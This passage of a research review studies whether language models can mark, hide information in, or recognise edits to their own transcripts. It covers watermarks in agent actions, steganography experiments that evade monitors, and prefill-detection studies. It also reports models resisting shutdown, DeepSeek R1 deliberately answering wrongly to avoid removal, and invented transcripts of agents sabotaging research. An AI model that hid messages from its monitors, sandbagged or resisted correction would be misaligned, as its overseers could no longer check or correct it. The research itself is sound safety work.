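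*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024), a follow-up by a team that included Christ and Gunn, concerns models whose weights anyone can download. Searches up to October 2026 found no follow-up in which researchers trained a model to both write and read such a mark.

### Watermarks in what an agent does

A thorough rewording can destroy a mark in an agent's prose, but it doesn't change which tools the agent called or in what order. In 2026, several research groups put watermarks in those choices. Their aim is commercial, since agents are expensive to develop and competitors can copy them by training on their output. The agent's text is also often unavailable as evidence. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On Protecting Agentic Systems’ Intellectual Property via Watermarking*, surveyed 29 commercial agent platforms and found that 24 showed users the agent's actions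 but hid its reasoning.

The AgentWM system relies on the fact that an agent can often do the same job in several ways, such as calling one tool that does everything or two smaller tools in turn. AgentWM makes the agent use some of these routes more often, with a different pattern for each customer. If a customer trains a copy on the agent's output, the copy picks up the pattern. In the main tests, AgentWM identified copies without error and reduced the quality of the agent's action sequences by at most 3 percent. Attackers who knew exactly how it worked could remove the pattern only by making the copy's action sequences about 36 percent worse.

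AgentWM therefore gives further evidence that a model can absorb a statistical mark from its training data, in this case a mark in the model's actions. But the detector checks for the pattern across many tasks, so it could not show whether someone had changed a single transcript.

*Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of steps missing from a transcript. Earlier schemes used the step number and a key to pick a set of favoured actions for each step. If someone deletes step 12, the old step 13 becomes step 12, and the detector compares every later action with the wrong set. The paper's scheme, SeqWM, uses the last few actions in place of the step number, so the detector can check any short run of actions without knowing its position in the original transcript.

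If the favoured set depends on the previous two actions, deleting an action can spoil at most three checks, its own and those of the next two actions. Deleting five actions from a run of 100 therefore spoils at most 15 of the 98 checks. SeqWM can also use several sets for each step, which multiplies both the number of checks and the number a deletion can spoil.

An and colleagues compare SeqWM to a message authentication code because one key can verify any fragment of the sequence. The resemblance is limited because SeqWM adds up many weak clues, some of which are expected to fail. A marked agent still picks actions outside the favoured set fairly often, so a few failed checks in a row don't show that a step is missing.

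TRACE comes closest to covering the case of an agent whose developer edits its transcript. It deals with resellers who offer another company's agent under their own name, or secretly replace it with a cheaper model. The reseller keeps the log of tool calls, results and actions, and can rewrite any of it before an investigator sees it.

Deleting steps breaks a mark tied to each step's position, and rewriting steps breaks a mark tied to their content, so TRACE uses two marks. The first influences which action the agent chooses and depends on nearby content. The second influences how many records the log holds for each group of decisions and depends only on the log's structure.

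The researchers tested TRACE on ToolBench, a set of tool-use tasks, and ALFWorld, a simulated household in text form. The marked agent succeeded as often as the unmarked one. On long tasks, the mark in the choice of actions reached z scores near 100, far beyond what chance could produce, and it was still detectable after 70 percent of the steps were deleted. Even heavy rewriting by a language model did not change the mark in the record counts.

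These results are excellent for proving who made an agent, but they make either mark alone a poor test of whether the log is complete and unaltered. An agent that relied on the mark in its actions could accept a history with most of its steps missing, and one that relied on the record counts could accept a history in which somebody had rewritten every step. Someone with the key might learn more by comparing the two, since heavy rewriting should damage the mark in the actions and leave the record counts intact. But this would at best reveal large changes, and a safety test might alter only one message.

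An agent marking its own actions could also hide little information in them. The proof for TRACE shows that each decision contributes at least half its entropy to the signal, and that a decision with only one possible outcome contributes nothing. A free choice between two equally good tools has one bit of entropy. An 8-bit check would therefore take at least eight such choices, and many steps in a real task offer no choice.

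## Experiments in which models hide messages in their own text

A sampler can hide a mark in a model's text because it has the key and chooses each word. Several research groups have tested what a model can hide without the sampler's help. Most worried that models might conspire with each other or conceal their reasoning, and none asked a model to authenticate its own transcript.

### Implicit memory

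Implicit memory, as Salem and colleagues define it, carries information between separate conversations in the model's own output, without any storage built for the purpose. It requires only that the model later read that output. This happens often in ordinary work, such as when a programmer asks a model to write some code and a week later pastes the code into a new conversation to have it improved.

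An agent's transcript does not strictly meet the definition, because the surrounding software stores it openly and deliberately gives it to the agent. But information hidden in a transcript would be passed on in the same way, and an agent reads its own output at every step.

In the cryptocurrency experiment, Salem and colleagues induced the memory through instructions or training. Besides long revision tasks, they name several pressures that could one day produce organic memory, which arises unprompted. Agents that pass work to each other might find hidden notes useful. Models are also getting better at codes and at recognising tests, and in some staged experiments they have tried to avoid being shut down, which would give them a reason to pass information to a later copy. Finally, text containing hidden codes could end up in training data, and later models could learn the codes from it.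 The paper calls this route highly speculative.

### Deleted messages and stale histories

A model can add to its implicit memory but can't reliably erase anything from it. Suppose a model hides a note in a document and later receives a version without the note. Another copy of the model may have removed it, or this may be an older version from before the note existed. The model can't tell which, so it can't conclude anything from the note's absence. Salem and colleagues therefore call implicit memory "append only". A hidden count of earlier conversations is likewise only a minimum, because the model may be reading an old version of the count.

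Self-authentication may not reveal that messages have been deleted. Suppose an agent has marked twenty messages, and each mark depends only on its own message. If someone changes a word in the twelfth message, its mark fails. But if someone deletes that message, the other nineteen marks remain valid. The agent could detect the deletion by making each mark depend on all the earlier messages too, because the thirteenth mark would then fail. Even these chained marks cannot reveal that messages were deleted from the end, because no remaining mark depends on them.

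Computer security has the same problem with rollback attacks, in which someone restores an old version of a file whose signature is still valid. The usual defence is a counter that only goes up, kept in hardware the attacker can't reach. A model has no such counter. It might check a clock through a tool, but the people who run the agent also control the tool.

Valid marks would show that the model wrote the surviving messages, but not that the history is complete or current. Developers could still restart an agent from an earlier point. They could also have the model write several versions of a step and keep the one they wanted to study, because each version would carry a valid mark. But this wouldn't help them test a history that the model would never have written itself, which safety tests often need.

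### Copying a message into ordinary text

The recent capability tests build on *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, a 2025 study by Artur Zolkowski and colleagues. As Salem and colleagues summarise it, the leading models of the time could not reliably hide even short messages without detection, but could when they had a scratchpad to work on or a scheme to follow. Karpov, Adeleke and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* that their models had only rudimentary abilities, which improved markedly with explicit guidance on how to hide information.

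*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested 34 models in more than ten thousand trials. Each model had to answer an everyday question, such as whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast, while hiding a regular sequence of numbers in the answer using a scheme given in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 did best. It hid 92 percent of the numbers correctly and got the whole sequence right 54 percent of the time when the sequence had four digits in total. At sixteen digits, it hid 29 percent correctly and never got the whole sequence right.

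Numbers with several digits caused much of the trouble. When every number was a single digit, Claude Opus 4.5 hid all eight correctly in every trial. Eight digits can carry about 26 bits, far more than the 8 or 12 bits needed for a useful check on a message. Capacity therefore does not seem to be the main obstacle, although Karpov's sequences were regular and so easier to reproduce than a checksum would be.

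Karpov used a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a monitor to look for hidden content. It saw the question and the answer but got no hint about the scheme, and it rarely noticed these numbers. It flagged about 1 percent of Claude Opus 4.5's single-digit answers, and at most 12 percent in any of the groups Karpov reports for three leading models. A monitor that knew the scheme could have read the numbers.

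Accuracy averaged over all lengths rose from 43 percent for Claude Opus 4 to 55 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. The newer GPT-5 models did worse than GPT-4.1, partly because they refused more often. In six of 644 trials, GPT-5.2 refused to hide anything but then wrote an answer that contained part of the sequence. Claude Opus 4.7 returned empty replies in a preliminary test. Refusals like these provide little evidence of what a model could hide if it had its own reason to.

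### Computing something without showing it

In all these tests the model knew, or could easily work out, what it had to hide. Hiding a calculation is harder, because each step depends on the result of the previous one.

Karpov tested this with arithmetic, equations and mazes, using five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. For each model he chose problems that it could solve by writing out its reasoning but not by answering directly. The model then had to solve them while appearing to answer an unrelated question. A trial counted as a success only if the answer was correct, the monitor detected nothing, and the model had failed the same problem both when it answered directly and when it wrote 400 full stops first. Writing full stops gives a model extra processing time without letting it record its working.

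The success rate was at most 11 percent for every combination of model and task, and usually zero. The full stops were more useful than the hidden reasoning. In all 128 comparisons where exactly one of the two methods succeeded for Claude Opus 4.6, it was the full stops. In an online post about an earlier version of the study, also called *NEST*, Karpov reports no successes in 83 trials with other models.

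Zolkowski and colleagues found one small sign of hidden reasoning. GPT-4.5 had to track which way someone in a maze was facing while it wrote about something else. It got about 75.5 percent of the answers right with two supplied schemes, against 72.1 percent without them. GPT-4.5 was no longer available when Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) repeated the experiment in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, so they used seven models of similar ability. Two of the seven improved with the schemes.

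But the instructions for hiding the reasoning also included a fuller explanation of the puzzle than the ordinary instructions did. When Schulz and colleagues added that explanation to the ordinary prompt, the whole gain from one scheme disappeared, and about half the gain from the other. A larger retest confirmed the remaining gain, at 3.7 and 5.3 percentage points, but the texts contained the hidden steps no more often than chance would predict. The researchers suspect the gain came from the instructions making the models work through the puzzle one move at a time. A better final answer therefore does not by itself show that a model used hidden text to reason.

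The main study by Schulz and colleagues compares three abilities:

- **Messaging:** hiding values that the prompt supplies.
- **Encoded reasoning:** calculating in a form that people can't read, but with no attempt to make it look normal.
- **Steganographic reasoning:** calculating step by step inside text that looks like an ordinary answer to a different question.

One of their puzzles works like a light switch that each instruction either flips or leaves alone, and the model has to track whether it is on. Another is a shell game, in which the model follows a ball under one of five moving cups. The researchers turned off the models' separate chain of thought, so the models could write out their working only in the answer itself. GPT-5-mini then rated how suspicious the answer looked, from 1 to 10.

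Eight leading models first tried this from instructions and examples alone. Several were good at messaging. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for instance, hid 87 percent of the values correctly with an average suspicion score of 1.2, no higher than ordinary text. In steganographic reasoning, almost every model was either accurate or inconspicuous, but not both. The first few hidden values were usually right and the rest were guesses. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out the first few steps internally and copied them into the text, which is messaging rather than steganographic reasoning.

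The researchers next trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good attempts. The model learned messaging almost perfectly in about a hundred training steps. In steganographic reasoning, it was only 69 percent accurate after 760 steps, on a puzzle where guessing scores 50 percent. When allowed to invent its own scheme, the model reached 99 percent in messaging within 140 steps but stayed between 54 and 59 percent in steganographic reasoning. A model can therefore learn to invent a workable hiding scheme, although the fresh copy that read the messages also received a description of the scheme.

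Training models directly on correct examples was the strongest method. The table gives the number of training steps each model needed to reach 95 percent accuracy or, for models that never reached it, the length of the training and the final accuracy. Guessing scores 33 percent on the running sum and 20 percent on the cups.

| Model | Running sum: messaging | Running sum: steganographic reasoning | Cups: messaging | Cups: steganographic reasoning |
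|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not in 1,400 (40%) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not in 10,000 (39%) | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not in 21,000 (52%) | 1,900 | Not in 19,000 (50%) |
| Inkling | 1,000 | Not in 2,000 (36%) | Not tested | Not tested |

Encoded reasoning took at most 200 steps in every case. The models could therefore learn to hide text and to calculate in an unreadable form, but struggled to do both at once. Schulz and colleagues suggest that a single run of the network may not have room to read the last hidden value, calculate the next, hide it and also continue a sensible answer. They did not design their experiments to test this explanation.

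The exception was a packing puzzle that required many arbitrary trial solutions. GPT-5.5 tracked the switch through 24 hidden steps without training, and gave the right final answer 92 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent when it had nowhere to write its working. None of the other eight models could do this without training, but Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned a nine-step version in about twenty training steps. The puzzle was probably an exception because a model could hide information in its arbitrary choices without making its visible answer worse.

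Even when the reward depended only on the final answer and on looking inconspicuous, a larger Qwen model learned the same task and began to record every hidden step correctly. This is some evidence that a hidden record can develop because it is useful, as organic memory would. But the researchers had supplied the scheme and asked the model to use it, and the monitor still rated the text as fairly suspicious when training stopped. Schulz and colleagues recommend that monitors pay particular attention to the many arbitrary choices in agents' transcripts.

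### Why a checksum is harder than a message

A model can copy a password into its text without understanding it, but it has to compute a checksum from every word of the protected text.

The switch puzzle gives a rough idea of the difficulty because its answer is the simplest possible checksum, a single bit that changes whenever any one instruction changes. Without writing anything down, GPT-5.5 was right in 45 of 50 trials with ten instructions but did no better than chance with 24. A checksum of this kind over a 200-word message would have at least 200 inputs and would miss about half of all random edits.

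In theory, a network like those behind today's models can compute such a sum over many inputs at once, so this limit isn't fundamental. The researchers also gave their strongest training only to small and mid-sized models, and tested the leading models only with prompts. A model might also use a vaguer check, based on a general impression of the text that it forms anyway, but that impression might not change if someone replaced one file name with another. Gu and colleagues' trained watermarks had a related weakness, since the models learned them poorly once the rule depended on more than one preceding word.

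A mark also can't easily protect the words that carry it, because choosing those words changes the checksum. The model could avoid this by hiding each message's checksum in the next message, but its latest message would always be unprotected.

The easiest solution would be for the model to do the arithmetic in its chain of thought and hide only the result. This would split the work into encoded reasoning and messaging, both of which models learn quickly. But it would work only if nobody read the chain of thought, since a developer who did would see either a checksum calculation or nonsense.

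Salem and colleagues' results suggest that private reasoning helps, but not always enough. Models that did not reason before answering carried the hidden tally forward without error in only 27 to 31 percent of cases, well below the rate for reasoning models. The researchers also tested a subtler scheme on GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on. When they gave it the exact bits to hide, 98 of 100 replies were correct, as judged by GPT-5.2 itself. When it also had to work out the bits from the conversation, only 18 percent were correct. These results show the same large gap between copying and computing, although the tests were not designed as a comparison.

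### Reading the mark back

Most tests of hidden messages record only whether the message got through, so they can't show whether a failure happened in writing or in reading. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, tested writing and reading separately. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 7,200 texts with messages hidden under six supplied rules. An ordinary program and a copy of the model that had written the text then each tried to recover the message. In 168 cases the program found a message that the model had missed.

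A model that failed to read its own mark would treat a genuine history as altered. The opposite mistake, treating an altered history as genuine, would be more useful to a developer who edits transcripts. Tailor and colleagues found evidence of something similar. They edited 58 texts so that the hidden message differed by one character, for instance from "me" to "ne". Gemini 3.5 Flash still gave the original message in 44 cases and the new one in only four. When they replaced the whole message, it gave the new one in 48 of 49 cases.

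Gemini was clearly getting information from the text, but it may have corrected small differences to make a more likely word, as people do when they overlook a misprint. A checksum looks random, so the model would have no likely word to substitute. But it would have just computed the value it expected, and if it misread a slightly different value as that one, it would accept the altered text.

In a related experiment, Schulz and colleagues changed one value in a model's hidden working and let the model continue. On the packing puzzle, 84 percent of the later values in one trained model and 71 percent in the other followed from the false value. The models relied on the hidden record without confirming that it was theirs. Nobody had trained them to check it, so this doesn't show that they couldn't learn to.

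### Could the weights hold a shared secret?

In most of these experiments, the researchers told both the writer and the reader how the message would be hidden. A model marking its own transcript would get no such instructions, so the copy that writes the mark and the copy that checks it would have to arrive at the same scheme from their shared weights alone.

Tailor and colleagues found a partial example. In 706 texts, the message appeared in patterns that the instructions had not specified, and Gemini 3.5 Flash had written 675 of these texts. For one such pattern, the researchers gave the same 158 texts, nearly all by Gemini, to fresh copies of all three models, which had been given the general rule but not told about the pattern. Gemini recovered 157 of the messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one. On a different set of 72 texts, Claude Haiku's score rose from 5 to 57 when it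 was given an explanation of how to extract the hidden symbols, which means that much of its difficulty had been in locating them.

*For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026) gave models even less help. One copy of a model described two words, knowing which one was the secret target. A second copy read the descriptions and had to identify the target. Both copies knew the game, but neither received a signalling scheme, special training or access to the other's reasoning. The researchers tested each of 300 word pairs twice, once with each word as the target, and counted a pair as a success only if the second copy was right both times. Random guessing would succeed on 25 percent of pairs.

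With no restrictions, the seven models scored between 69 and 100 percent, often by stating which word was the target. Shirnin and Kudelya then told the writing models to avoid obvious signals and counted a trial as a failure if GPT-4o-mini detected one. Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 92 percent, Gemini 3 Flash scored 64 percent, and the other five scored between 5 and 39 percent, several of them near chance. Pairs from different model families scored lower than pairs of the same model.

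Two copies of at least one leading model can therefore agree on a signal without arranging it in advance. But the signal had to convey only one bit, both copies knew to look for it, and the inspector was a weak model that checked only for obvious hints. An agent reading its own transcript would need to suspect that an earlier copy had marked it. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) cites preliminary work suggesting that separate agents need shared materials, repeated contact and common knowledge to agree reliably on compatible schemes.

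Agreement also doesn't make a scheme secret. People who have to meet in a city without arranging a place tend to choose a famous landmark, which economists call a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this idea to compare how more than 20 models coordinate without communicating. A focal point works because it is the obvious choice, so an outsider has a good chance of guessing it too. For copies of one model, the obvious choice might be one that no human would think of, but the developer could try to find it by running another copy and asking it to play the reader.

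A model could try to build a real key from its weights, which contain billions of numbers that people can't interpret. As with a trained watermark, the developer could still get a valid mark by having the model write the false passage. If the model tried to prevent this by marking only what it wrote in genuine situations, it would first need to identify those situations without using marks.

The private convention might also not last if the developer trained the model further or replaced it with a newer version during a long project. Shirnin and Kudelya found weaker results between model families, which suggests that such changes could matter, but they did not test successive versions of one model.

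None of this would protect a developer who never looked for a mark. An automated test that rewrites a few messages and then runs the model would break a crude private code just as surely as a strong one, and the code would only need to stay secret until somebody thought to check for it.

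## Experiments in which models judge whether their history was edited

A model that could tell its own words from a forgery would have little use for a hidden mark. People can often spot a forged letter in their own name because they know how they write and what they would never say. Wang and colleagues tested whether language models have a similar ability, which they call prefill awareness. Four of the six researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI models.

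### Planting an opinion about origami

A model may object to an outrageous statement in its history no matter who wrote it, so an objection wouldn't show that the model had detected an edit. Wang and colleagues therefore used questions about trivial preferences, such as whether the model would rather knit a scarf or fold origami. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 questions, with instructions to avoid politics, ethics and anything with a correct answer, and 1,527 remained after the researchers removed duplicates. They put each question to a model in seven wordings and kept it only if the model chose the same option every time. Claude Opus 4.5 had 652 stable preferences.

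The researchers then tampered with the record in one of three ways:

1. They wrote the start of the model's reasoning, which leaned towards one option and broke off mid-sentence.
2. They wrote the first 25 or so words of the model's answer.
3. They invented a whole earlier reply, after which the user asked for one final answer.

The researchers could not write into the Claude models' hidden reasoning, so for the first kind they opened a section labelled as thinking in the visible reply. In the main tests, the tested model had itself written the false text when separately asked to argue for a given option, so the forgeries were fairly close to its own style.

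Wang and colleagues measured detection and resistance separately. For detection, they told the model afterwards that someone might have inserted text into its replies, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. They counted resistance when the model's final answer moved away from the planted position, even if the model hadn't noticed anything odd. In one example of resistance, Opus 4.5 received a planted opening in favour of colour-coded folders, finished the sentence, and then said it would actually lean towards text labels.

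### Noticing an edit and resisting it

The researchers report detection as balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on edited and on unedited texts. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50 percent. Opus 4.5 scored 67.6 percent when the planted reasoning argued against its preference. It never flagged an unedited text, so it caught about 35 percent of the edits. It caught a similar share of the planted openings and 9 percent of the invented earlier replies.

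Opus 4.5 resisted 48.6 percent of the reasoning edits, more than it detected. In 25 percent of trials it went back to its own preference while claiming to have written the planted text, and in another 11 percent it disowned the text but followed it. With planted openings, it disowned the text but followed it in 28 percent of trials. Across all models and conditions, detection and resistance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08.

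Resisting an edit and detecting it seem to depend on different clues. When the planted text argued against Opus 4.5's preference instead of for it, the model's odds of resisting were about 32 times higher, but its odds of detecting the edit were only 1.7 times higher. Style mattered more for detection, at least in the Claude models, which flagged far more edits when another model had reworded them.

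Resistance and detection diverged further in a test with 331 questions on more serious topics. Some concerned everyday ethics, and others asked whether the model would endorse statements about seeking power or deceiving people. Opus 4.5's resistance to reasoning edits rose from 48.7 to 86.8 percent, while its balanced accuracy in detecting them fell from 67.2 to 52.7 percent, close to chance. It dismissed the planted text as overthinking or complained that the question was leading, but hardly ever suggested that someone else had written the text. A model can therefore behave well after a prefill without recognising it.

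### How much the question matters

Opus 4.5 did much better when asked in other ways. When it could reason before answering, its balanced accuracy on reasoning edits rose from 72 percent in that comparison to 96 percent. Under the strongest prompting, it detected 95 percent of these edits. The improvement did not come only from flagging more texts as edited, since a balanced accuracy of 96 percent means false alarms on at most 8 percent of unedited texts. On invented earlier replies, its score rose from near chance to about 70 percent.

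A warning at the start of the conversation also raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points. But it made Opus 4.5 more likely to move away from its own earlier reply when that reply was unedited. This happened in 12 percent of trials, up from 1 percent without the warning.

The 95 percent figure probably overstates how well Opus 4.5 recognizes its own reasoning. In 97 percent of its explanations for flagging a reasoning edit, the model mentioned an odd structure, mostly the visible thinking label, which it rarely produces for casual questions. An agent whose reasoning normally appears in its own place in the transcript wouldn't have this clue. But the label can't fully explain the result, because the unedited example answers in the paper have it too. The explanations may also not give the real reasons for the model's judgements.

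For planted openings, 77 percent of the explanations mentioned a voice that did not sound like the model's, and 57 percent mentioned claims it would not make, such as having tasted a snack. For invented earlier replies, half of the explanations mentioned a contradiction between the earlier reply and the final answer. That contradiction exists only if the model has already departed from the invented reply, so in these cases resisting the reply may have led the model to detect it.

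The ability varies greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 89 percent of the reasoning edits and 66 percent of the planted openings, with few false alarms. Four of the eight models, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, hardly flagged anything. (Each model had its own set of stable preferences, so the scores are not strictly comparable.)

### Agents with a bad record

Wang and colleagues also tested models on the kind of history that safety testers use: 500 invented transcripts in which an AI agent does something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research or copying its own weights to another computer. They cut each transcript near the end, let the tested model write the next message, and then asked it who had written the earlier ones. Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88 percent of the transcripts.

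This figure has no control group. A fair comparison would need transcripts in which Opus 4.5 had actually done such things, and the researchers could not easily get it to produce any. The model may have recognised that it did not write the text, or it may deny any conduct that bad. The questions about power-seeking are some evidence against a general habit of denial, because the model treated the planted text there as its own mistake. However, that text expressed an awkward opinion, which is much milder than a record of sabotage.

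Newer models usually declined to continue the misconduct, and GPT-5.2 declined about 94 percent of the time. These refusals are weaker evidence of good character if the models recognised the history as false.

For harmless transcripts, the researchers could include proper controls. Six models each worked through 50 real software bugs from SWE-bench, 100 ordinary conversations and 100 longer agent tasks. The conversations and agent tasks used Petri, a testing tool in which one AI model plays the user for another. Each model then read complete transcripts, some its own and some by other models, and judged whether it had written them. The table gives the lowest and highest balanced accuracy across four wordings of the question.

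| Model | SWE-bench | Conversations | Other agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52–80% | 51–55% | 50–73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53–86% | 49–59% | 46–75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67–81% | 42–55% | 49–67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41–58% | 54–74% | 50–78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46–57% | 50–51% | 47–53% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48–52% | 44–61% | 50–52% |

The Claude models did best on software and were near chance on conversations, while GPT-5.2 did the reverse. A model with a general sense of its own authorship should not vary this much. Rewording the question also raised Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench from 54 percent to 86 percent, when the new version explained how prefills work and what to look for. The test was easier for Claude models than the scores suggest, because the researchers left out transcripts by other Claude models, which would have been the hardest to tell from their own.

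Some of the models' right and wrong answers had little to do with who wrote the transcript. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to claim a transcript as their own if the software fix had worked. In one case, Gemini claimed a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and said it remembered the whole thinking process. Opus 4.5 sometimes relied on formatting tags that the testing software had left behind by accident.

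### Finding the odd reply out

Each model in these tests read different transcripts, so the models are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues therefore gave 14 models the same 198 conversations from public datasets. In most versions of these conversations, they replaced one of the assistant's replies with text from another source. Each model rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that a particular reply came from a different source than the others.

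The ratings were scored by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen edited item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen unedited one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Opus 4.6 did best with 0.80, so it rated the edited item higher about four times in five. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.34, meaning it usually rated genuine replies as more suspicious than edited ones.

None of the tested models had produced the original conversations. They had to notice that one reply did not fit the rest, which a model can do without recognising its own writing. This skill is still useful for an agent whose developer has changed one message in fifty. The models were worse at finding the exact edit. Opus 4.6 scored 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it had to name the sentences that someone had inserted or changed.

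The models rarely mentioned tampering unless asked about it. When the researchers told them only to continue the task, fewer than 1 percent of replies from any model referred to it. In one example, the researchers replaced a reply in a conversation about a Holocaust denier with a passage about the software LangChain. Claude Sonnet 4 put the chance of tampering at 100 percent when asked, but when told only to continue, it responded to the original conversation and didn't mention the software.

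This silence doesn't prove that the models failed to notice an edit. It may be harmless, since they had a task to finish and nobody had asked them to comment. They also simply carried on about as often in edited conversations as in unedited ones, so there was little sign that they were acting on what they could detect without saying so. A model that wanted to exploit its awareness of an edit would also keep quiet, but its later behaviour would change.

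### "I'm a pirate!"

An earlier experiment tested whether two open reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, could detect edits to their chain of thought. The researchers let each model reason through a mathematics problem, threw away the second half of the reasoning and altered the first half. The model then continued from the altered version, gave its answer and said whether anyone had modified its reasoning. The researchers told it in the prompt that its reasoning would be modified in half of the trials.

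In the crudest version, the researchers replaced the last remaining sentence with "I'm a pirate!" DeepSeek R1 reported a modification in 42.2 percent of cases and GPT OSS in 1.4 percent. When the researchers required R1 to name the sentence most likely to have been modified, even if it had detected nothing, it picked the right one 56.8 percent of the time. In one trial, R1 generated text questioning whether it had written the sentence and suggesting a modification, then continued its task of arranging people around a table.

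Both models missed most of the subtler changes too. Even when the researchers deleted or inserted a large share of the words, the models noticed less than half the time, and they noticed missing sentences least often. When another model had paraphrased a sentence, they identified it at about the rate of chance. The researchers suggest that gaps don't stand out because chains of thought are often repetitive and a little incoherent. GPT OSS also had trouble understanding that anyone could change its reasoning, so its low score may partly reflect confusion about the question.

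R1's false alarms matter just as much for self-authentication. On ordinary multiple-choice questions about marketing, it wrongly reported tampering in 0.1 percent of cases. When the researchers told it that they would remove it if it did too well, it chose wrong answers on purpose and reported tampering in 20 percent of unedited cases. It often lost track of which wrong answer it meant to give and mistook its own confusion for tampering. A model that is hiding something may therefore be worse at judging whether its history was edited, at least if its reasoning is as muddled as R1's.

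### Disowning what a model would have refused

In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) put harmful text into models' replies, which Wang and colleagues had avoided doing. They tested ten open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 1,085 harmful requests. They began each reply with an opening designed to make the model comply, let the model finish, and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

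In the cases where the planted opening had changed whether the model refused, the models still claimed 25.3 percent of the replies as intended. This rate means little without knowing how often a model claims its ordinary replies, so the researchers calculated a recognition gap:

gap = share of ordinary replies claimed − share of prefilled replies claimed

Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, at 74.1 percentage points. It claimed about 87 percent of its ordinary replies as its own and 12.7 percent of the prefilled ones. The models with 3 or 4 billion parameters showed almost no gap, or claimed the prefilled replies more often.

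The results were quite different when the researchers asked, "Did anyone tamper with your response?" The three larger Qwen models nearly always said no, whether the reply was prefilled or ordinary. Qwen3-14B would therefore say that it had not meant to write a reply but deny that anyone had interfered. Its disavowal seems to have been a negative judgment of the reply rather than a judgment about who wrote it.

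Nguyen and colleagues tested this explanation by editing the weights of six models. Earlier work had found that a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests depends largely on a single direction in its internal activity, meaning a particular pattern of values across many units. The edits stopped the models from producing any activity along that direction. The recognition gap fell to within 6 percentage points of zero in all six. The models' explanations fit this result, since the reasons they gave were mostly policy, safety or a lack of intent.

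Removing a random direction also closed part of the gap in several models, and in Qwen3-14B it closed about as much as removing the refusal direction did. Some of the effect may therefore come from general damage to the model. The evidence that the refusal direction has a specific effect is clearest for Gemma-3-27B, where the gap averaged 17.6 points after the random edits, close to where it started, but was 2.4 points after the refusal direction was removed.

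In a further test, the prefilled opening was harmless text unrelated to the request. Two Qwen models that had large gaps on harmful text showed practically none here. They could disown a forgery only if its content was harmful. Both Gemma models tested this way recognised the harmless forgeries at least as well as the harmful ones, so they must have used some other clue, perhaps that the text did not fit the question.

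Nguyen and colleagues also trained nine models to give the right answer to the first question. The gap grew in every model with at least 8 billion parameters, but the models did not get better at answering the question about tampering. Most of them also became more likely to comply with harmful prefills. A developer could not rely on this kind of training to get an honest model to report forged messages.

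### Comparing the text with a stored intention

A model might also recognise a forgery because it had been about to say something else. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), Asvin G. of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic looked for this inside Meta's Llama-3.1-70B.

G. and Lindsey first found a form of recognition that models don't report. Models trained to act as assistants are less uncertain about the next word when they continue their own text than when they continue another model's. Five models from different companies read answers to the same 20 questions, and each was least uncertain when reading its own. The effect was almost absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest in those of about 70 billion. It may be little more than familiarity, because a model's own text consists of words that it considered likely. G. and Lindsey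 also found an internal signal that tracks how surprising each incoming word is. Raising or lowering that signal raised or lowered the model's uncertainty about the next word.

The other mechanism involves a plan. In 50 attempts at thinking of a food and explaining why it is interesting, Llama's assistant model concentrated on far fewer topics than the version without assistant training. The assistant model seems largely to settle on a topic while reading the question. When G. and Lindsey began its answer with the words "Haggis is", its uncertainty stayed higher through the rest of the answer than when the user had asked about haggis.

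To find out whether the model uses this plan to detect forgeries, G. and Lindsey told it there was a 50 percent chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer. The model then had to answer the question, analyse its answer and judge whether the beginning was forged. While a model reads, the software saves intermediate results for every word, called keys and values, which the model uses when it writes later words. Using a technique called patching, G. and Lindsey could replace the keys and values for the user's question with those from a different question, without changing the visible text.

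In the first experiment, the researchers tried to cause a false alarm. The model answered the open question about a food with no planted text and correctly reported that the answer was its own. The researchers then replaced the saved results for the open question with those for a request to describe haggis, and the model wrongly reported that someone had prefilled its answer. They could produce this mistake in all eight subject areas they tried, including sports, inventions and philosophers, but the swap had to come at the right moment. Swapping at the first word of the answer worked in five areas.

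The second experiment did the reverse. The model received the open question and a planted opening about haggis, and correctly detected the prefill. G. and Lindsey then swapped in the saved results for the haggis request, so that the planted text matched what the model had apparently been about to say. They tested this in the five subject areas where the model reliably detected a short prefill. Before the swap, the model gave a probability of 56 to 99 percent to the verdict that its answer was prefilled. Afterwards, the probability was below 1 percent in four areas and 16 percent in the fifth.

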